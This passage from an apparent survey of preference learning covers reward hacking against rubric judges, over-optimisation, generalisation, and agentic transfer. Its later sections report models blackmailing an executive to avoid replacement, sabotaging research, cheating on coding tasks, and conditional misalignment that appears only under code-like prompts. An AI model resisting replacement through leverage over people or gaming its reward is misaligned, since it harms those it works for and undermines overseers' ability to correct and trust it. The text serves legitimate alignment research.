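The problem persists when the scorer is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these judges do better on validation tasks than judges that answer directly, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is trained against them.

Models exploit written rubrics too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from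 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

A better training judge reduces this exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical criteria during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

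Judges without the rubrics still preferred the model from before this training, even with the stronger judge. The rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including particular content, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. As with the word-count rule, a judge could apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the fault. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training on medical rubrics, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Exploitation began between steps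 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. The researchers suspect that in the other two experiments, the model produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

### What slows the decline

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to stop training early, and a KL penalty may do little more than that. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty's strength. They warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

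The training reward keeps rising, so a developer needs another measure to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest one that does not require a stronger judge. The model generates answers when given the rubric, and the developer measures how much less probability the model assigns to those answers without it. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

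Larger reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ got smaller as proxies grew. In the earlier example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the gold score there from 1.79 to 2.24.

Larger reward models also worked better in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, where Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. Answers tended to get longer with the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters), while their length stayed much more stable with the largest (72 billion). The largest also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, though the two had similar RewardBench scores, at 92.0% and 95.2%. The reward model with the best RewardBench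 score didn't always produce the best policy.

With the small reward model, training collapsed early despite a KL penalty. Changing how the loss was averaged and limiting extreme rewards moved the best checkpoint before collapse from step 350 to step 950. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without these changes or the penalty.

Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the reward model's own training data, because prompts unfamiliar to it often led to instability or collapse. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, where programs could check answers more reliably. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage had lowered performance on AIME25 by 2%.

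Some losses occurred even with familiar prompts. After RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model that could answer with or without extended reasoning dropped from 70.8% to 50.1% on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people like and following instructions exactly. Later training, including a stage with programmed checks, raised the score to 90.2%.

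An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can use the lowest score. If three models each overrate one answer in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate the same answer only once in a billion. But models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to reward length, and taking the lowest score won't correct an error they share. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

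To avoid the extra models that ensembles require, Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell 18.0 points from its peak with 30% hidden and 16.4 points with 50% hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were at most about two points higher than with the full rubric, so much of the benefit would disappear if the developer stopped training at the peak.

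More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the true improvement that any policy can achieve with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1% and $K$ is large, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 17%, from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which isn't true of real answers. Even so, a curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels.

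This limit applies when the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about how good the answers are. The developer can instead collect new comparisons of the answers that the policy has started to produce, and train a new reward model on them. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that the gold score rises by an extra $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 4.5$ from 1.79 to 4.28. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round. They also expect the formula to break down when rounds become too short, and each round here would cover a distance of only about 1.1.

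## Do the gains hold for new people, new tasks and new languages?

Users send a preference-trained model requests that no annotator judged, so the training is only useful if its effects carry over to those requests. Chaudhari and colleagues list generalisation to new prompts among the strengths of RLHF models, but a new prompt can differ from the training data in several ways. Suppose a developer trains a model on American contractors' comparisons of workplace emails written in English, and the nurse from the earlier example then asks it for a resignation letter.

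| What changes | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | Nurses compare the drafts instead of contractors | The two groups want similar things |
| The users | Hospital staff phrase requests differently from the people whose prompts were used in training | The model recognises the same request in other words |
| The kind of task | She wants a summary of her contract | What makes a good email also makes a good summary |
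| The language | She writes in Korean | The model connects what it learned in English with its knowledge of Korean |
| The difficulty | The letter has to meet eight conditions | The model is able to meet them all |
| The property judged | Someone checks whether the letter reveals her medical history | The answers that annotators preferred also protected privacy |

These requirements are largely independent. A model could write excellent Korean and still put the nurse's diagnosis in the letter. (Whether the gains survive when a model acts through tools is a separate question.)

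Statistical theory mostly addresses a simpler case, new examples from the same source as the training data. For this case, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. They assume that the reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the training data cover those features adequately. The coverage assumption may fail when the language or task changes, and more data from the old source won't necessarily help.

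### New annotators and new customers

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the preferences of the fifth, rotating the group they left out. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% for the unseen group and 72.4 ± 0.4% for annotators in the training set. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance.

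The trained policies did about as well with unscreened judges who had supplied no training data as with the judges who had. But OpenAI hired those judges through the same vendors as its other contractors, so the test can't show what people outside that labour market would prefer.

The new users also differed only modestly from the others, because the customers whose prompts OpenAI kept for testing used the same interface, usually to try out an earlier InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, which customers generally had not phrased as instructions. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

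The choice of training tasks also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections that pair standard language-processing tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Both models also did worse than a model trained only on contractors' demonstrations, so preference learning can't fully explain the gap. The public collections concentrate on tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

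InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, although both were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure how often the model succeeded. They noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT handled questions with false premises badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain leave its altered state. They suspect that the training data contained too few such questions for the model to learn to challenge the premises.

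### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of producing answers: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. The main experiments used LLaMA 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023.

The summarisation models were trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, then tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The instruction-following models were existing ones from AlpacaFarm, a public research project, and were tested on three sets of instructions. The first contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training data. The second, AlpacaEval, collected instructions from other public datasets. The third, Sequential Instructions, contained requests with several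 steps, where later steps often built on earlier ones. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

They measured generalisation by the gap between a model's score on familiar inputs and its score on shifted ones. A smaller gap means that more of the performance carries over, but the better model to use on shifted inputs is the one that scores higher on them. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 50% is a better choice for those inputs than one that falls from 45% to 40%, even though its gap is larger.

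RLHF scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on every test set. In summarisation, all three methods did worse on news articles, by similar amounts. On AlpacaEval, the gaps between familiar and new instructions were also similar, although RLHF's win rate against the supervised model was about 3.5% higher than on familiar instructions. RLHF had a much smaller gap only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues conclude in their abstract that RLHF generalises better, particularly under large shifts, but they call the results mixed in their discussion. On the easier shifts, RLHF's advantage came mostly from already scoring higher on familiar data.

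Some of that advantage might also come from length, since RLHF models tended to write longer answers.

Kirk and colleagues infer that the drop in performance from Reddit to news summaries came from the supervised model. The reward model predicted human preferences 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Annotators also agreed less about the news summaries, which lowers the best possible accuracy, so the reward model may not have become any worse. Best-of-16 depends on both models, so a worse reward model should have widened its gap between Reddit and news, but the gap was the same as for the supervised model alone.

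RLHF also made summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Those from the RLHF model shared more wording and were closer in meaning than those from the supervised model, although a third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore the variety. It lowered the quality of the summaries and made them even less varied. (What users lose when answers become more alike is a later subject.)

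### Comparing training methods

A single win rate can hide differences between qualities such as factuality, safety and conciseness, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) scored them separately. The study compared AlpacaFarm's supervised version of LLaMA 7B with PPO, DPO, best-of-16 and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO, all starting from that model. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B.

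The differences were largest for safety. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe help with a harmful request, at a sampling temperature of 1. Only the first dataset was used in training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (training source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
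| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The gap between ORPO and DPO was 7 points on the familiar source and 43 points on DataAdvisor, so a developer who tested only familiar requests would have badly underestimated the difference. PPO and DPO wrongly refused at most 5.2% of harmless requests, so they didn't achieve their low rates by refusing everything.

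As Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't fair, because that model had seen no safety data and the others had. The four trained methods all used the same mix of general and safety data, so the differences between them are more informative.

Best-of-16 did badly because it could only choose among the supervised model's answers. But if each of those answers had an independent 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful on only 23% of requests. The actual failure rate of 73.9% means that either the safe answers were concentrated on a few requests or the reward model often scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

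Results for factuality were less clear. The drops in factuality that Janiak and colleagues report don't consistently support their description of supervised fine-tuning as the weakest method on unfamiliar data. Between familiar instructions and AlpacaEval, the share of answers judged at least as factual as the reference fell by 18.8 points for PPO, 13.5 for the supervised model and 10.3 for DPO. At a temperature of 0.1, the share fell slightly more for DPO than for the supervised model.

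The ability to refuse harmful requests also transferred better than the quality of the refusals. Janiak and colleagues checked whether correct refusals offered the user an ethical alternative. On this measure, DPO's score fell by 31 points on BeaverTails and 19 on DataAdvisor, and PPO's fell by 21 and 34. The DataAdvisor references were especially detailed and constructive, so part of the drop there is due to a harder standard.

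The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time on whether a response answered a harmful request, but only 63.2% of the time on conciseness. The conciseness rankings are therefore less reliable.

### DPO's implicit reward on shifted data

Developers can use the reward implied by a DPO model to label more pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with separately trained reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested each model on five others.

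On familiar data, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. It also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they kept the prompts but took the answers from a different model.

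The choice between a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward affects developers who repeatedly generate answers, label them and train again. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds on Gemma 2B. The share of its answers preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length, rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% when the separate reward model chose the labels, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

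Lin and colleagues tested how well a model ranks existing answers, whereas Janiak and colleagues, who found good safety results for DPO, tested the answers a model writes. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, since Rafailov and colleagues had found almost no relation between the two abilities in DPO models that wrote summaries.

### Harder tasks

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a request contained several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Kirk and colleagues found the clearest advantage for RLHF on the Sequential Instructions set, which tests something similar.

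Janiak and colleagues also tested on Sequential Instructions, which they say differs from the training data more in difficulty than in wording. Their factuality results don't show the same advantage for PPO. At a temperature of 1, PPO scored 2 points lower on Sequential Instructions than on ordinary instructions, while the other five methods scored 2 to 9 points higher. The two studies used different judges, and Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better answer overall rather than judge factuality. Janiak and colleagues had also added safety data to PPO's training.

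Both studies scored a model's answers against reference answers. If the reference answers also got worse on harder requests, a model could make more mistakes on those requests and still win as often, so a higher score on the harder set doesn't mean that the model made fewer mistakes there.

A sequence of steps is also only one kind of difficulty. People can check each step separately, even if the model struggles to complete them all. Other tasks are hard to judge, like the programs in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Developers would like to train on easy examples that people can judge correctly and get good behaviour on hard ones that they can't, but Sequential Instructions doesn't test that. One discouraging sign is that the Claude 2 reward model studied by Sharma and colleagues was less reliable on the hardest misconceptions.

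### New languages

Most languages have little preference data. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained in one language could improve a model that answers in another. They tested summarisation in six languages and dialogue in three, using small models from Google. These models had already been through supervised fine-tuning in the language of the answers, so only the preference data came from another language.

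Reusing a reward model in another language consistently produced better answers than supervised training alone. Fluent speakers preferred the new models' answers to the supervised model's in the language pairs they judged, in some cases more than 70% of the time. Language-model judges gave similar results across many more pairs. For summarisation, Wu and colleagues also tried translating the preference data and training a new reward model on the translation. Averaged over all 30 language pairs, this won 57.5% of comparisons with the supervised model, while reusing the original reward model won 58.8%.

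A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest overoptimisation as the reason. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a policy that writes Spanish can exploit the error, but one that writes German rarely produces those words. They found only weak evidence for this. A count of the words in a summary explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores within its own language and 63% in others.

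Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into four languages and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then measured how often each model chose the better answer on a translated version of RewardBench.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on that language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained on that language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained on English |
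|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Chinese, chat questions only | 68.7% | 54.7% | 69.8% | 58.7% |
| Chinese, reasoning questions only | 52.6% | 79.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

English training gave the higher average in every language, but in Chinese the better training language depended on the type of question. The English-trained Llama was barely better than chance on chat questions, as was the Chinese-trained Llama on reasoning questions. Reasoning questions include mathematics and computer code, which translation can easily damage, so English training may have done better partly because its data was not translated.

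Hong and colleagues explain the result differently. They found that English training changed the model's internal representations least, and argue that preserving those representations helps the model generalise. The two explanations are compatible, because noisy data could also change the representations more.

English-trained reward models can therefore be the best available choice and still lose a lot of accuracy. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scored 90.4% on the original English test and 69.6% on the Chinese version, losing about half its advantage over chance. GPT-4o, used as a judge, dropped from 86.7% to 72.1%. Errors in the translated test could account for some of these losses.

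Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to label answers from Qwen2.5 7B in each language, then trained Qwen on those labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model improved Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all four languages, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish. They worked at least as well as labels from the reward model for the target language.

None of this shows that speakers of other languages want what English speakers want. The test by Hong and colleagues assumes that an answer preferred in English is still the better one after translation. Wu and colleagues make a similar assumption and note that it may fail where culture affects the judgement. Testing these assumptions would require original judgements from speakers of each language, like those in the Community Alignment dataset.

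### Properties that nobody labelled

Developers may hope that training a model on general preference data, which record the answers people liked, also makes it more honest, fair or discreet. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested this on Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, using about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model was trained with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then with either PPO or DPO. The table shows changes averaged over the four models and both methods.

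| Property | Test | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise 983 immoral acts as immoral | 31% better | Both stages |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that invite offensive text | About unchanged | Small rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Respond to 1,152 biased statements | 150% more bias | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% less accurate | SFT |
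| Privacy | Keep 1,800 pieces of personal information secret | 12% more leakage | PPO or DPO |

The 31% is a relative improvement. On average, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of the immoral acts before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

This is weaker evidence of moral learning than it looks. Every act in the test was immoral, and the researchers asked whether it was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, where yes was the wrong answer, and agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. If training made the models say yes more often, it would improve the first score and worsen the second. Li and colleagues attribute the increase in bias to sycophancy. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

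Greater compliance could also explain the privacy result. In that test, a user gave the model personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked the model to reveal it. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness comparisons teach a model to satisfy the latest request without teaching it why the earlier instruction mattered.

Some of the failures came from the data. The researchers found that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the model some toxicity, and training on the comparisons then reduced it. For a question about whether blonde people are dumb, the preferred answer was that some stereotypes are well-founded.

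Preference learning doesn't always make models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, all but the smallest InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3. OpenAI had told its contractors to consider truthfulness, whereas Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful. The tests also differed, since Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA's questions in multiple-choice form, while people judged InstructGPT's written answers. Still, the contrast suggests that a property is more likely to improve if annotators are asked to consider it.

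InstructGPT's apparent improvement on toxicity came from training that made it better at following instructions, including instructions to be toxic. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

### Results on newer models

None of these experiments used a model released in 2025 or 2026. Janiak and colleagues published their comparison in 2026, but their main results come from the same 2023 base model that Kirk and colleagues used. They confirmed that most preference-learning methods reduce variety, at least when measured by similarity in meaning, with ORPO as the exception. They also report consistent trade-offs on Qwen2, a 2024 model family.

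In 2025, NVIDIA reported that training its Nemotron-Cascade models on unfamiliar prompts was unstable. This suggests that reward models still have trouble with such prompts, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the reward models lose on them.

The language results seem the most likely to hold for newer models, because both Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer to pretraining on many languages. Li and colleagues' figures for stereotypes, truthfulness and privacy are a poorer guide to newer models, because they all come from models with at most 7 billion parameters and from one 2022 dataset whose annotators had little guidance on these topics. Li and colleagues do expect similar trends in larger models.

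## Does training on conversations carry over to autonomous action?

A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone reads it. An agent is a model that acts through tools. It can send an email, delete a file or transfer money, then use the result to choose its next step. If the nurse asks a chatbot for a resignation letter and gets a bad one, she can ignore it, but an agent with access to her mailbox may send the bad letter to her manager before she has seen it.

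Moving from conversation to autonomous action changes more than a new language or a harder request does. An agent's early steps determine what it encounters later, so one mistake can lead it into a situation unlike anything in its training. It also reads text from people other than the user, such as emails and web pages, and some of that text contains instructions. Small failure rates add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in about 1% of ten-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks.

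Comparisons between chat answers contain little information about how a model should act on its own. An annotator who preferred the politer of two resignation letters written for a nurse never had to consider whether the model should send the letter without asking her, or search her other emails for her manager's address.

### Claude 4 in staged dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the system prompt (the standing instructions given before any user's message) told the model to serve American interests. The model then read emails showing that the company was adopting a global strategy, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared the new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

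Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after a small change to the prompt. No model was asked to blackmail anyone, and models often did such things even when instructed not to.

The scenario was built to make blackmail look like the only way to succeed, so these figures don't estimate how often agents blackmail people. Its emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board. Models did nothing harmful when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. But Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test, so the artificial setting may have lowered the rates.

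Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded misconduct.
2. Other training, such as on coding tasks, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

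They think the gap was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was ordinary chat RLHF data without tool use. That had been enough while people used the models mainly for conversation.

They argue that better safety data reduced the misconduct and that conduct kept improving during later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence about the second, because that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A run on Anthropic's full mixture of coding and other tasks would have been a stronger test.

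### What reduced the misconduct

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on the model.

The first approach was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior. Claude generated scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and a language model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well. Training on these reduced misconduct only to 15%, although in every example the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests.

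The researchers then generated new answers using a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thought, and removed that prompt before training. Both the old and new answers showed only good conduct, but the new ones more often explained why the harmful option was wrong. After training on the new answers, misconduct fell to about 3%.

In a third dataset, the user rather than the model faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer. For example, a nurse might ask whether to backdate a record so that a patient is treated sooner. The dataset had only 3 million tokens and no tool use, but it worked as well as the largest set of staged dilemmas.

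| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on conversations can therefore carry over to action, at least in these tests, but the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

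Training on the advice data also produced the least misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The broader test matters because a model can do well on a staged dilemma after practising on similar ones. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

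Kutasov and colleagues took another approach, training a base model on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems before training it on ordinary chat transcripts. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The 65% comes from a different starting model and a single dilemma, so it isn't comparable with the 22% above.

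None of these remedies is preference learning. The dilemmas and the advice were examples to imitate, and the model learned from the documents by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Another experiment comes closer because it used reinforcement learning, though not necessarily with a reward learned from human comparisons. The researchers took chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful, and the user's message stayed the same. When these tasks were mixed with the originals, the model's conduct in the staged dilemmas improved slightly faster. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

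In one test that involved preference learning, the researchers selected transcripts using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF instead of a language model with instructions. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct even less. The researchers believe the preference model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in this setting. If so, the problem lay in the reward as well as in Claude, and more training against the same reward would not have fixed it.

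Anthropic made the models, the training data and the tests, and it sells Claude, so outside replication would be valuable. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results, and that a score of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in these dilemmas doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

### When training on chats repairs only chats

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tests chat-based RLHF more directly. The researchers used coding tasks on which a model could get full marks by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind.

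MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the cheating models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. A developer who had tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked completely. More varied RLHF helped with the broader misconduct, so the problem was the narrow range of situations covered in training rather than RLHF itself.

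In 2026 other researchers tried to produce the same broad misconduct in two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks and also cheated on some new ones. But they scored close to zero on six tests of broad misconduct taken from the Anthropic study. Telling a model during training that cheating was evil, while still rewarding it for cheating, made no difference. The UK's AI Security Institute had found some broad misconduct in a similar experiment, but not consistently across models or runs.

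Differences between the set-ups might explain this. Anthropic's main experiment first taught the model about the cheats through documents, while Kimi and GPT-OSS discovered them by trial and error. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also got broad misconduct when it described the cheats in a prompt instead. Fine-tuning the open models on insecure code did make them misbehave broadly, so their reinforcement learning may have been too short or too narrow to have the same effect.

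These results make it doubtful that cheating on code generally leads to broad misconduct. They don't test whether chat-based RLHF fixes misconduct only in chats, because the models showed almost no broad misconduct to fix. The 70% figure therefore still rests on one company's experiment.

Dubiński and colleagues show how a partial repair of this kind can happen. They use the term conditional misalignment for misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad examples in training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chats and insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, either plainly or with a system prompt telling it to write its answer as Python text.

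| Insecure code in the training mixture | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

In the Python format, the model misbehaved as broadly as models in earlier studies of emergent misalignment, giving harmful advice and expressing extreme opinions as well as writing bad code. Training on chats taught it to behave well in ordinary conversations but left its behaviour in code-like settings mostly unchanged.

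Training on chats afterwards worked better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chats. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common with the Python format as without it, but the higher rate was only 0.41%, much lower than what remained in Anthropic's agentic tests. The researchers used imitation rather than RLHF and asked single questions, so their result supports the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the size of the effect.

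A developer can test for this problem only by guessing the right cues, some of which are not obvious. Inoculation prompting describes the bad behaviour as acceptable while the model trains on it, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. It cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Anthropic has begun to use it in production. Dubiński and colleagues used it while training GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they often did when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

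Anthropic's use of the method differs in several ways. For example, its models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, each feature reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

### Missing coverage, old habits or shallow change

Kutasov and colleagues think pretraining determines how a model behaves in agentic tasks when safety training doesn't cover them. Science fiction contains many AI systems that turn on their makers, and the staged dilemma reads like the start of such a story, so blackmail by the AI is a likely continuation. On this view, safety training had too little influence because it didn't cover such tasks, and the misconduct took the form it did because of pretraining.

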